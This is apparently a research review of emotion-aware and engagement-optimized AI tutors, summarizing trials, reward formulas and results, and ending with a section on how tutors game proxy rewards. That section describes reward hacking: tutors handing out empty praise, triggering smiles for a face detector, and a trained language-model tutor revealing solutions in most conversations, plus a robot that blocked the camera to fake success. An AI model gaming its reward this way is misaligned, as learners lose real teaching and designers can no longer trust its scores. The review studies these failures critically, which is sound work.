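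The trial also doesn't show whether the detector contributed anything. Students with the supportive tutor heard more encouragement than the others, and no group heard the same encouragement at random moments. Encouragement may help struggling beginners in the second half-hour even if the tutor doesn't detect their emotions.

In *Tough Love*, another experiment on computer literacy, students read information while an animated character reacted with pleasant or unpleasant emotion. The character's emotions influenced only the students with little prior knowledge. This supports the idea that beginners are more sensitive to a tutor's tone, which also means the wrong tone can harm them more.

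### Companions in maths lessons

Beverly Woolf, Ivon Arroyo and Winslow Burleson added emotional support to geometry lessons with a tutor called Wayang Outpost. According to Education Week, students wore a bracelet that measured pulse and skin moisture, sat on a cushion that distinguished nine postures, and used a mouse that measured how hard they squeezed it. A camera tracked their eyebrows, mouth and nose. Together, the sensors correctly identified changes in students' emotions a little more than half the time.

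Animated learning companions such as Jane and Jake mirrored the student's emotion and then offered encouragement. They praised effort, following the psychologist Carol Dweck's argument that children work harder when they believe intelligence can grow. According to *Does It Affect You?* (Kraus, Betancourt and Minker, 2022), the designers also proposed giving bored students other activities or more challenging projects, and helping frustrated students understand why they had failed.

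Woolf told Education Week that students who used the tutor for a week had pass rates on state tests 10 per cent higher than those of peers who had spent the same time learning geometry in a regular classroom. State tests are a more realistic measure of learning than a laboratory quiz. But Woolf was comparing a complete tutoring system with an ordinary class, so the hints and individual practice could account for all of the difference.

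Some other findings bear more directly on the companions. Students seemed to get bored more slowly than with the version without emotional support, and after the lessons they were more likely to agree that maths is important and to believe they were good at it. Woolf also reported that the system seemed particularly effective for students in special education. These findings fit the pattern in AutoTutor, where support helped the students most likely to be struggling.

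The results differed considerably between girls and boys. Girls began the studies less confident than boys, and those who used the tutor ended them more confident. Boys often switched the companions off to get on with the work. Arroyo and others reported in 2013 that girls worked more productively and expressed pleasant emotions most often with a female companion, while boys learned more with no companion and did worst with a female one. These gains and losses could cancel out in a class average, making the companions appear to have no effect.

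Graesser and D'Mello found little sign that students responded differently to characters of different genders or ethnic groups. Graesser thought that saying the right thing at the right time mattered more than the character's appearance, but said this might change if students had to keep the same companion for weeks or months. The two teams also studied different students, mostly undergraduates for AutoTutor and often high-school pupils for Wayang Outpost, and teenagers may well care more about who is giving them advice.

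### Does it help to respond at the right moment?

To find out whether detection is useful, researchers need a comparison group that receives the same help at moments unrelated to emotion. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman included one when they tested UNC-ITSPOKE, a version of the spoken physics tutor ITSPOKE. The tutor used the sound and wording of a student's answer to detect uncertainty, a state close to confusion.

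UNC-ITSPOKE responded only when an answer was correct but uncertain. A student might say, with a rising voice and a long pause, that two falling objects have the same acceleration. An ordinary tutor would mark this as correct and move on, although the student may have been guessing. UNC-ITSPOKE instead restated the correct answer with a fuller explanation for easier material, and asked follow-up questions for harder material. It changed the teaching, whereas the supportive AutoTutor had changed only its remarks.

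Forbes-Riley and Litman randomly assigned 72 students to three versions of the tutor. One gave the extra explanations after uncertain answers, another gave them after randomly chosen answers, and the third gave none. According to D'Mello and colleagues' review, students who received explanations after uncertain answers learned slightly more than the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who received more of these explanations tended to learn more, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomize the number of explanations, and students who give many correct but hesitant answers differ from those who give wrong ones.

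Detection errors were part of the problem. The tutor often missed uncertainty, so it gave fewer extra explanations than its designers had intended, and students' experience was closer to that of the comparison group. In a 2012 study, Forbes-Riley and Litman had a hidden person do the detection instead, and the tutor responded to disengagement as well as uncertainty. Motivation rose significantly among the students who received the new responses most often, and disengaged students no longer tended to be less successful at the task. The result suggests that the responses themselves were useful, but schools can't provide a hidden person for each student.

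DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues (2018) also found mixed results in *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training*, which used TC3Sim, a simulation game that teaches first-responder skills. They built some detectors from physical sensors and others from the game's log, and wrote several kinds of motivational message for frustrated trainees. When triggered by log-based detectors, messages meant to strengthen trainees' belief in their own ability improved outcomes in one of two experiments. One success in two experiments is not enough for a designer to rely on the effect, even if the successful experiment was well run.

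Kraus and colleagues studied when a small humanoid robot called NAO should offer help to university students solving puzzles. Each puzzle showed five patterns that belonged to a group and five that did not, and the student had to work out the rule to classify a new pattern. In one round of puzzles, the robot offered help at one of three preset times, chosen at random, such as thirty seconds or three minutes into the puzzle. In the other, it offered help when a webcam program detected signs of confusion (a lowered brow or tightened eyelids) or frustration (raised brows).

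The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four levels of help. At the first level, the robot gave hints only on request. At the second, it announced that a hint was available, and at the third, it gave a hint without being asked. At the fourth, it stated the solution and selected the correct answer on the student's screen. The researchers recruited 40 students and analysed the answers of 37. After each round, the students rated the robot from 1 to 7. "Concentration" in the table is their own rating of how much mental effort went into learning.

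| The robot's help | Usability, preset time | Usability, emotion | Concentration, preset time | Concentration, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints on request only | 3.81 | 3.96 | 5.05 | 5.33 |
| Offers a hint | 3.81 | 3.71 | 4.56 | 4.61 |
| Gives a hint | 3.91 | 3.89 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Solves the puzzle | 3.90 | 3.37 | 4.56 | 5.37 |

The robot never offered unrequested help to the students in the top row, so its timing could not have affected them, yet their concentration ratings still differed by 0.28 between the two rounds. The differences in the next two rows are smaller than that. Emotional timing made little difference to usability or concentration when the robot only offered or gave a hint.

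When the robot solved the puzzle, students rated it significantly less usable with emotion-based timing, and they also found it harder to understand. Their concentration appeared to rise, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063) and came from only nine students. Kraus and colleagues suggest that these students trusted the robot less and so checked its answers more closely. That might have helped them learn, but the study measured students' impressions and did not test learning.

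A lowered brow can also mean concentration, so the robot may often have interrupted students who were concentrating, which would explain why they disliked its timing. Kraus and colleagues say that a tutor should not always act on confusion and frustration, and recommend combining the emotion with other information, such as what the student knows.

### Changing the lesson or the tone

The GazeTutor experiment, which D'Mello and colleagues also review, shows that a response can improve learning without making students feel more motivated. The system used an eye tracker to detect when a student stopped looking at the tutor or the picture it was explaining. It then told the student to pay attention and repeated the part she had apparently missed. Although inattention is not an emotion, it often comes before boredom, which the designers hoped to deal with early.

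Forty-eight learners each studied four biology topics, using the responsive version for some topics and the comparison version for the others. Their reports of motivation and engagement did not differ between the versions, but they scored higher on questions that required deep reasoning after using the responsive one. The repetition alone may explain the higher scores, regardless of the eye tracker, because the study did not include a version that repeated material at random.

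GazeTutor and the supportive AutoTutor helped different groups of students. With GazeTutor, students with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially, average students gained a little, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. This makes sense if the response has to match the reason for the difficulty. Repeating an explanation can help a capable student who was daydreaming, but a student who looked away because she couldn't follow it will hear the same confusing explanation again, after a reprimand. She might have done better with AutoTutor's encouragement, though she would also need a different explanation.

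Language models make it much easier to change the lesson, because a designer can describe the student's emotion in the model's instructions and ask for a suitable reply. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor built this way. One program classifies the student's typed messages as engaged, bored or neutral, and another looks for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear or disgust in the student's face. The system reduces both results to positive, neutral or negative. It instructs the language model to challenge students whose emotion is positive or neutral and to motivate those whose emotion is negative.

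This plan leaves out most of what matters about learning-related states. Neither program has a category for confusion, and both give the same kind of encouragement to a student bored by a problem that is too easy as to one close to tears.

Kar and colleagues tested MathBuddy with 30 people aged 15 to 55, most of them from the researchers' university. Each person had two sessions of at most ten minutes, one on geometry and one on probability. The system detected emotions in both sessions but used them in only one, and participants did not know which. They generally rated the tutor higher when it used the emotions. Their pleasant facial expressions also lasted longer, averaging 1.14 seconds compared with 0.93.

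The difference of about a fifth of a second was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was one of three such comparisons. The other two, for neutral and negative expressions, showed no significant difference, and neither did the emotions in participants' typed messages. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that people smile when they are sarcastic or frustrated. Yet in the heading under which they report the longer smiles, they claim that empathetic responses enhance learning.

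The study could not have shown that responding to emotions improved learning. Participants took a six-question knowledge test before the first session and another after the second, so any improvement would reflect both versions of the tutor together. Kar and colleagues report no scores from either test. MathBuddy may teach better when it uses emotions, but the evidence from users is only that they liked that version more and smiled slightly longer.

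In a separate test, Kar and colleagues used software instead of learners. They gave several language models recorded maths conversations to continue, and a scoring program compared each model's next reply with a reference reply. For the best model, emotion detection raised the share of replies rated better than the reference from 59 to 82 per cent. When the same model had longer and more detailed teaching instructions, the share was 46 per cent with or without the detected emotion. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on how the designer words the rest of the instructions.

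A smaller model's score fell from 28 to 21 per cent when it was told the student's emotion but not how to respond. Adding advice to motivate bored students and challenge engaged ones raised the score to 37 per cent. With the detailed instructions, the score fell from 33 to 12 per cent when only the emotion was added, then rose to 35 with the advice. Information about the student's emotion helped this model only when the designers also specified a teaching response. A program rated the replies, and the scores do not measure student learning.

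### When a wrong response does little harm

All these tutors often misread students. In MathBuddy's trial, participants reviewed their own conversations and corrected the system's emotion labels. Only 57 per cent of its "negative" labels were right, and it recognized just 15 per cent of the neutral moments. The true figures may be worse, because people who start from a suggested label tend to accept it. MathBuddy's designers had set it to choose any sign of emotion over a neutral reading, because they assumed a tutor could respond more usefully to emotion.

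Whether this is a sensible choice depends on what the tutor does next. If a response gains b points of learning when the detector is right and costs c points when it is wrong, and a share p of its alarms are right, each response is worth on average

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive only if p is greater than c / (b + c). Suppose a kind remark does 2 points of good for a frustrated student and half a point of harm to anyone else. The remark is worthwhile if more than 20 per cent of the alarms are right. Solving the problem for the student might do 3 points of good if she is hopelessly stuck but 6 points of harm if she was about to succeed, so at least two in three alarms must be right. These point values are invented, but the frustration detector in Bosch and colleagues' computer lab was right in about 21 per cent of its alarms, which is just enough to justify the remark but far too low to justify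 giving the solution.

The harm a response can do also differs between students. A beginner who is mistakenly encouraged loses a few seconds, while the knowledgeable students in the AutoTutor trial seem to have learned less when the tutor sympathized with them early on. For such students b is close to zero, so even a perfect detector would not make the response worthwhile. A tutor can avoid much of this harm by checking its estimate of the student's knowledge before it responds, and by letting the student ignore the hint or companion or switch it off, as the boys using Wayang Outpost did.

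## What happened when tutors were trained on detected emotion or engagement?

Few studies have let a tutor learn from detected emotion instead of following written rules, and most of those involved small groups of young children. In the trial that based the tutor's reward only on facial expressions, children's expressions became more pleasant relative to a comparison group, but the researchers did not compare how much the two groups learned. Children learned more words from a later robot whose reward also included language learning, though that may not be why. Larger studies have looked at behaviour, such as finishing a practice session or returning the next day. In some, behaviour and learning both improved, and in others the two were largely unrelated.

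### A robot rewarded for children's faces

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put a furry robot the size of a teddy bear in three preschool classrooms near Boston for two months. Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught the Spanish words, while the robot played alongside the children and gave hints and encouragement. After each task, the robot showed an emotional reaction, which was the only part of its behavior that the learning algorithm controlled. It could act excited ("Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!"), thoughtful, frustrated, amused or tired, or it could do nothing.

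A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimates valence (from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100) from the face. The robot's reward was

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first half of the formula rescales valence to run from 0 to 100, so the reward has the same range. Suppose a girl's valence is 20 and her engagement is 70. The robot's reward is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66. If she then smiles and her valence rises to 70 while her engagement stays the same, the reward rises to 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 70 = 76, even though she hasn't learned any new words.

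When choosing a reaction, the robot could take into account whether her last answer was right and whether she had touched the tablet in the previous five seconds. Neither was part of the reward, so the robot could learn which reaction to a wrong answer made her smile but not which one helped her get the next answer right. However, the game controlled the lesson, so the robot could not drop the difficult words or make the game easier. This left it few ways to gain smiles at the expense of learning.

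In the comparison group, the robot never changed its starting policy, which was mostly to mirror the child's emotion. Gordon and colleagues analysed data from 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group. They excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Average valence rose by 7 points between the first and last sessions with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the comparison robot (p = 0.025).

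The rise of 7 has a standard error of 6, so it could easily be chance, and most of the contrast comes from the comparison group's fall. The groups did not differ significantly in the first or last session, so part of the result may reflect where each group happened to start. Training was also far from complete. In the later sessions the robot still chose a quarter of its reactions at random, and its policy was still changing when the study ended.

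A more basic problem is that the study used Affdex both to compute the robot's reward and to measure the result. Valence could have risen because the children were happier, or because the robot had found reactions that produced expressions Affdex scored highly. Gordon and colleagues report no second measure, such as an observer's judgment, that could distinguish between these explanations. They tested the children's Spanish before and after, and found that children most often learned the words the game repeated most. But they report the results for all the children together, so the study doesn't show whether the emotion reward helped or harmed learning.

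The researchers also compared each child's face in the ten seconds before and after the robot's gestures. Valence rose when the robot nodded and fell sharply when it acted sad. When it yawned, valence rose but engagement fell, perhaps because the children found the yawn funny but not very interesting. A robot rewarded only for valence would therefore have had an incentive to yawn more often. The actual formula used weights that the designers chose in advance, adding 0.2 to the reward for each point of valence and 0.6 for each point of engagement, so a yawn increases the reward only if valence rises by more than three times as much as engagement falls.

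Another robot, a chess companion for children built by Leite and others, used the change in valence as its reward. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), the robot measured the child's valence before and after each attempt at empathy, and its empathy had a positive effect in a preliminary study with 40 children. An advantage of rewarding the change is that the robot gains nothing when a child is already cheerful because she is winning.

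Outside teaching, people have deliberately used their facial expressions to train machines. When Li and colleagues had 561 museum visitors train a program to play a Mario game, those who were told that their expressions would count exaggerated them. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) reported that a program that used its user's facial expressions needed about 137 corrective button presses instead of 624, though the study tested only one practised user. The smile of a child learning the Spanish word for "monkey" is much weaker evidence of how well the robot teaches, because she is not trying to tell it that.

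### A reward that included learning

Three years later, members of the same MIT group tried a reward that combined engagement with learning. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) worked with 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or still learning English. Once a week, for six to eight sessions, the robot told a child a story while a tablet showed the pictures. It asked questions along the way and then invited the child to retell the story. The reward was

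r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

with each half scored from −100 to 100.

The engagement score depended on how active the child's face was and whether she answered the robot's question. Affdex estimated facial activity, and the software sorted the estimate into four levels based on that child's own range. If she answered, she scored 25, 50, 75 or 100, with the most active face scoring highest. If she did not answer, she scored −100, −75, −50 or −25, so any answer scored higher than no answer, however active her face was. The face score did not measure pleasure, since a frown can move the face as much as a smile.

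The learning score came from the child's retelling. She scored −100 if she reused nothing from the robot's sentence, 0 if she reused a phrase with familiar words and grammar below her level, 50 if the phrase had either a new word or grammar at or above her level, and 100 if it had both.

One child might answer with the most active expression but repeat nothing from the story, while another might answer with an almost still face and then use a new word in a sentence at her own level.

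- Lively child: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Quiet child: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 62.5

If engagement had been the whole reward, the lively child would have scored 100 and the quiet one 25. Park and colleagues, however, included engagement in the formula because they worried that the robot would otherwise always choose the stories with the hardest language.

The robot took its stories from a library of 81 picture books and used the reward to choose how difficult their language should be. A second group of children had the same robot with a fixed sequence of stories, and a third had no robot. All three groups took a test of 25 uncommon words, such as "donned" and "clamor", choosing one of four pictures for each word. The last column of the table is an estimate that allows for guessing, assuming that children who do not know a word pick the right picture a quarter of the time.

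| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Words known at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized robot | 74% | 51% | About 8 of 25 |
| Fixed sequence of stories | 75% | 61% | About 5 of 25 |
| No robot | 79% | 75% | None |

The difference between the two robots is statistically significant (p = 0.028). The test was also fairly demanding for this field, because each word appeared in only one story and children took the final test after all the sessions, weeks after they had last heard some of the words from the robot.

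Children with the personalized robot also seemed more engaged on measures that were not part of the reward. Wrist sensors recorded more electrical activity in their skin, a sign of arousal, and the children leaned towards the robot more often. This is better evidence than a rise in the reward the robot was trained to increase, but the skin readings were already higher during the greeting, before the robot began its story, and the children also leaned back more often.

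The two studies are only weak evidence that a tutor needs learning in its reward, even though the storytelling robot raised test scores and the Spanish robot was only shown to affect facial expressions. The Spanish robot could change only its emotional reactions, while the storytelling robot matched the difficulty of the language to the child, which probably improves learning whatever the reward. A robot that chose books from the child's vocabulary alone, without a camera, might have done just as well. Park and colleagues had no group whose robot was rewarded only for engagement or only for learning. Gordon and colleagues did not compare word learning between their groups, so nobody knows whether the reward based only on faces failed to improve learning.

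### Choosing help for a million students

Other tutors have been trained on logs instead of students' facial expressions. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, used the logs of six science courses run by CK-12, a US non-profit. When a student answers a practice question wrongly, the software shows one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or the first letter of the answer, before asking her to try again. For several months it chose the help at random, so the researchers could compare 43,355 pieces of help fairly.

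They then trained a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each choice separately. For each question, the program estimates the average reward from each option and picks the one with the highest, so every student who gets that question wrong sees the same help.

The platform's designers wanted to increase both knowledge and engagement, but they could observe neither directly. Together with the researchers they listed seven measures they could calculate from the logs, and chose this reward:

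R = 0.4 × correct on the second try + 0.6 × estimated ability

The ability estimate comes from the student's first answers to all the questions in the session. The second try is partly for engagement, on the assumption that helping a student past the current question keeps her going.

The choice of reward can change which help a student sees. The table shows the results for one biology question about proteins in cell membranes.

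| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the second try | Estimated ability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.167 | 0.025 |
| Hint explaining the prefix "mono-" | 69% | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.088 | 0.363 |

A tutor rewarded only for the second try would show the paragraph, which gives the most detail. The combined reward favours the hint, because students who saw it did better in the session as a whole. That advantage is uncertain, because the two ability estimates differ by slightly less than the margin of error on each.

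Across 1,336 biology questions, the measures agreed only loosely. Help that improved the second try tended to improve ability (a correlation of 0.27) but had almost no relation to whether students got the next question right (0.04). The confidence students reported at the end of a session, the measure closest to a feeling, was nearly unrelated to all the others. Schmucker and colleagues suggest that this is because the software gives harder questions to students who are doing well. Training a tutor to make these students feel confident would have meant optimizing for something that barely tracked their performance.

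The researchers looked more closely at 178 questions on which the choice of help clearly affected ability and estimated what would happen if they trained the program on different measures. A session counts as completed when the student reaches ten correct answers.

| Trained to increase | Correct on the second try | Estimated ability | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 | 80.6% |
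| Second try | 67.2% | 0.250 | 81.6% |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 | 81.9% |
| Completed sessions | 57.3% | 0.237 | 81.7% |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 | 82.0% |

Completion is the closest measure to engagement here, but training the program on completion did not produce more completed sessions than training it on ability. The differences in the last column are well within the margin of error. A single hint has so little effect on whether a student finishes that the program could rarely identify the best hint for completion.

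A standard rule of thumb shows how weak the signal is. A researcher needs roughly 16σ²/δ² students per option to have a good chance of detecting a difference δ between two options, where σ² is the variance of the measure. With the average figures for the biology course, telling the best help from the worst takes about 70 students per option when the measure is the second try, about 640 when it is ability and about 760 when it is completion. Designers therefore have a practical reason to reward whatever happens immediately after a hint, even if they care more about what happens later. Schmucker and colleagues did this for many questions, using the second try when the data were too noisy for the combined reward.

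In a randomized comparison covering more than 166,000 live sessions, the trained program did better than randomly chosen help in all six courses. In biology, success on the second try rose from 58.5 to 68.3 per cent, completed sessions rose from 67.6 to 71.2 per cent, and estimated ability also rose. A measure of engagement and a measure of performance improved together, but they overlap because a student completes a session by answering correctly. The study had no later test, and most of the questions were about recalling facts.

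### A higher score in simulation

When a tutor runs on a language model, designers can also optimize its instructions. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a router, a program that chose among twenty sets of instructions for a Dutch company's AI tutor based on the school subject and topic. One set has the tutor ask the student to explain the topic to it, and another has it ask a series of guiding questions.

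The company wanted students to go on to formal exercises after talking to the tutor, but few did, so the router had little direct evidence to learn from. The researchers instead used a proxy reward. A second language model read each conversation and answered fourteen yes-or-no questions about it, and the reward was a weighted sum of the answers. Each weight was based on how strongly that answer correlated with experts' ratings of 138 conversations.

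Some of the weights are odd. A student who sends more than three substantive messages adds 0.315 to the sum, while one who shows understanding adds only 0.150 and one who shows curiosity lowers it by 0.161. These weights may describe 138 conversations accurately but be a poor target, because a tutor can get students to send more messages without improving their understanding. Thanks and other friendly remarks from the student add almost nothing (0.008), which is to the designers' credit.

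The router first learned from students simulated by a language model. Its conversations with them scored 0.694 on average, compared with about 0.64 and 0.65 for two fixed sets of instructions, a highly significant difference. Chang and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 359 Dutch high-school students and 656 conversations in March and April 2026. The advantage disappeared with these real students, as the router scored 0.565 and the company's usual instructions scored 0.569.

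Students went on to exercises after 20.8 per cent of conversations with the router and 19.6 per cent of those with the usual instructions (p = 0.76). With about 330 conversations in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be around six percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Students more often went on to exercises after higher-scoring conversations, which gives the proxy some support. But when the researchers compared sessions by the same student, exercise answers were not significantly more accurate after higher-scoring conversations.

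For about a fifth of its conversations, the router picked instructions partly at random to gather more varied data. These conversations had the highest uptake of exercises, at 28.1 per cent, and the lowest accuracy on them, at 64.3 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the usual instructions. Neither difference is statistically significant and the numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that engagement and learning moved in opposite directions.

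Chang and colleagues also report that the router made teaching more efficient, because among conversations of at least five turns, those with the router were about three turns shorter. This is weak evidence, since the difference was not significant across all conversations. The tutor also partly determines how long a conversation lasts, so comparing only the longer ones can mislead. And a student may stop early either because she has understood or because she is fed up.

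In simulation, the router often chose instructions that ask the student to teach the tutor. Once it began learning from real students, it shifted towards a set called "Coach", which tells the tutor to be warm, guide the student step by step and begin every response with brief praise or acknowledgment. Coach conversations scored 0.622 on average, compared with 0.558 for those in which the student taught the tutor. Since Coach combines praise with step-by-step help, the trial can't show which of the two raised the score. Tutors trained in simulation have sometimes come to overuse praise, but nothing in this trial shows that the Dutch tutor did.

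### Students who keep practising

Companies often justify optimizing engagement by arguing that students who keep using a program will learn more. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) tested the related assumption that the way students use a program predicts how well they will do. They used EdNet, a public collection of logs from an app that prepares people for the TOEIC, an English exam. The study shows how far a measure of engagement can stand in for a measure of knowledge, although no one was optimizing either measure.

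For each of 5,000 active learners, the researchers split the question attempts into an earlier and a later half. They used the earlier half to sort learners into five groups by study habits, such as how often they watched videos, read explanations or changed their answers. They then checked what a learner's group predicted about the later half.

| Later outcome | Share of variation that the groups account for |
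|---|---|
| Staying active across later sessions | 10.6% |
| Finishing the questions in later sessions | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on first attempts without help | 0.3% (not significant) |

Study habits predicted whether learners would keep practising much better than whether they would answer correctly. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because accuracy was measured on each learner's last twenty unaided answers, and chance alone can shift a score on twenty questions by ten percentage points or more. Even when Lyu and colleagues grouped learners with a model trained on their right and wrong answers, the groups explained only 1.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy, though this was several times as much as study habits explained.

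This evidence gives no good reason to expect that learners would answer better if a tutor steered them all towards the habits of the most persistent learners. They might not become more persistent either, since the most persistent learners may have chosen those habits because they were already motivated. The study measured outcomes only on the app's own questions, so it doesn't show how the learners did in the real exam.

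### Reminders and streaks

Many learning apps try to bring people back with reminders and streaks, which count how many days or weeks in a row someone has studied. The companies constantly test these features but publish little about their effects on learning. According to *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026), the language app Duolingo reported that highlighting streaks increased daily users by 1 per cent and the number still active after two weeks by 3 per cent. These figures measure only app use. Khan Academy, an online education platform, dropped its streaks because it worried that losing one could discourage students.

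Aulagnon and colleagues ran their own experiment with a maths app in Peru over six weeks of the summer break in 2022. They randomly assigned 60,000 children in grades 4 to 6 to receive messages about their streaks, personalized reminders, generic reminders or no messages. Only 5.3 per cent of the children who received no messages opened the app. Personalized reminders raised this by 3.8 percentage points and streak messages by 2.8. Among children who opened the app, those with streak messages came back in more weeks.

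On a maths test the following week, the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the group without messages. This is encouraging, and unlike the Duolingo figures it measures learning. But only about 1,500 of the 60,000 children took the test, and the streak messages raised the share who took it from roughly 2.3 to 3 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the test-takers in the streak group would probably not have taken it otherwise, so the two groups of test-takers may have differed in ability or motivation. The streak group also did not score significantly higher than the groups that received reminders.

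A smaller German experiment, *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* (Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2024), found no gain in learning from reminders. It followed 85 pupils aged 10 to 12 who used a vocabulary app for 36 days. One group received a reminder on about 16 of those days, chosen more or less at random, and the other received none.

| Pupils | Share of days on which they studied |
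|---|---|
| Never reminded | 71% |
| Reminded, on days with a reminder | 69% |
| Reminded, on days without one | 60% |

Pupils in the reminded group studied more often on days they received a reminder than on days they didn't. But on reminder days they studied no more than pupils who were never reminded, and on the other days they studied significantly less. Nobbe and colleagues suggest that pupils had come to depend on the reminders. Average scores on vocabulary tests were almost the same, at 77 per cent for the reminded group and 76 per cent for the other, although the test data were noisy because many pupils tested themselves at the wrong times.

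An app that optimized its own reminders could easily overestimate their benefit from this pattern. Suppose its reward is 1 if a pupil studies that day and 0 if she doesn't, and it compares the same pupil's days with and without a reminder. It would find a benefit of nine percentage points and learn to send more reminders. Its estimate would have grown during the experiment as the gap between the two kinds of day widened, even though reminded pupils were studying no more than they would have without reminders. The app could detect the error only by comparing them with a group that never received reminders.

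Reminders may work better when they support a plan the pupil has made. Nobbe and colleagues cite an earlier study by Breitwieser and others in which pupils who planned when they would study kept up their vocabulary practice better, and reminders of the plan increased their practice further. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* describes PROMPT, an app that helps children decide when and where they will study and then reminds them of their decision. A group of 130 children tried it for 36 days alongside a vocabulary app.

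## How does a tutor come to game the signal?

Training makes a tutor repeat whatever raised its score, and there are often easier ways to raise a score for emotion than teaching well. In simulation, tutors have learned to hand out encouragement and give away answers. No study has yet shown a tutor doing this in response to the detected emotions of real learners, although some of the conditions for it exist in real classrooms.

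### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

In the bracket example, praise and an easy equation scored better than redoing the bracket but taught less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers this case. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π earns on the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it earns on the real goal. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

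J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here π asks students to redo the bracket, while π′ praises them and moves on. Switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the teaching worse.

Skalse and colleagues proved that designers can hardly ever rule out gaming. If a tutor may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists, not that training will find it. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, and they also show that other safe pairs of proxy and goal always exist when the tutor can choose only from a finite list of policies.

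Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to how designers work. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the goal under some ordinary way of behaving, and they consider it hacked if optimizing it leads to worse results than the ordinary behaviour did. In their traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times among ordinary drivers, but that correlation can disappear once software starts to maximize average speed.

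Engaged concentration correlates with learning in ordinary lessons, so a designer might reasonably choose it as a proxy for learning. But those lessons weren't designed to produce concentrated faces, and the correlation may not hold in lessons that a tutor finds by searching for ones that do. The definition also suggests a practical test, comparing delayed test scores under the trained tutor with those under the tutor it replaced.

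Detected emotion can diverge from learning in at least five ways. The table shows how far researchers have observed each one in tutoring.

| Route | With real learners | With simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the expression and not the feeling | Possible in one robot study, but not shown | Not shown |
| Raising the feeling without teaching | Not shown for a tutor trained on emotion | Observed |
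| Exploiting detector errors | A detector has failed when the tutor changed, but no tutor is known to have exploited this | Not shown |
| Losing unhappy learners | Dissatisfied students do leave, but no tutor is known to have gained from it | Not shown |
| Changing what learners want | AI help has lowered persistence, but no tutor is known to have learned to do this for reward | Not shown |

### Moving the expression and not the feeling

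A face detector scores the student's expression, so anything that changes that expression can earn the tutor a reward. A tutor might show a grinning cartoon just before each camera reading. A student stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12 smiles back, and the detector records delight even though the student feels as stuck as before.

Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case in robotics. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, and the scoring software counted this as a success. In tutoring, the nearest case is the Spanish-teaching robot's yawn, but it is not a clear one, because a child who laughs at a yawning robot may well be amused.

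The length of each reading affects how easily a tutor can game the signal. Butko, Theocharous and colleagues (2011) studied videos of one-to-one teaching and found that even people had trouble judging a child's mood from a single frame, whereas software that used 10 to 30 seconds of video performed very well. A polite smile usually lasts a second or two, so it can dominate a score based on one frame but will barely change an average over half a minute.

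### Raising the feeling without teaching

A student can also feel better without learning anything. Praise, an easy equation or the finished answer may please her, and a perfect detector would correctly report that she is pleased. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the software exploits a gap in its environment, such as a bug. The fix is generally to change the reward in the first case and to repair the environment in the second. Empty praise results mostly from a flawed reward, so detecting emotions more accurately would not solve the problem.

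The clearest demonstration comes from a tutor rewarded for its student's correct answers. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a second one that played the student. After each conversation about a maths problem, the simulated student tried the same problem several times with the conversation still available. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any of the models judging the conversation rejected it, for example because the tutor had revealed the solution.

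In an invented example, 90 per cent of a student's attempts are correct when the tutor tells her the answer, and 60 per cent are correct when it guides her. With no penalty, telling earns the tutor a reward of 0.9 and guiding earns 0.6. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4, which is less than the reward for guiding.

The results followed this pattern:

| Tutor | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
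|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Trained with no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

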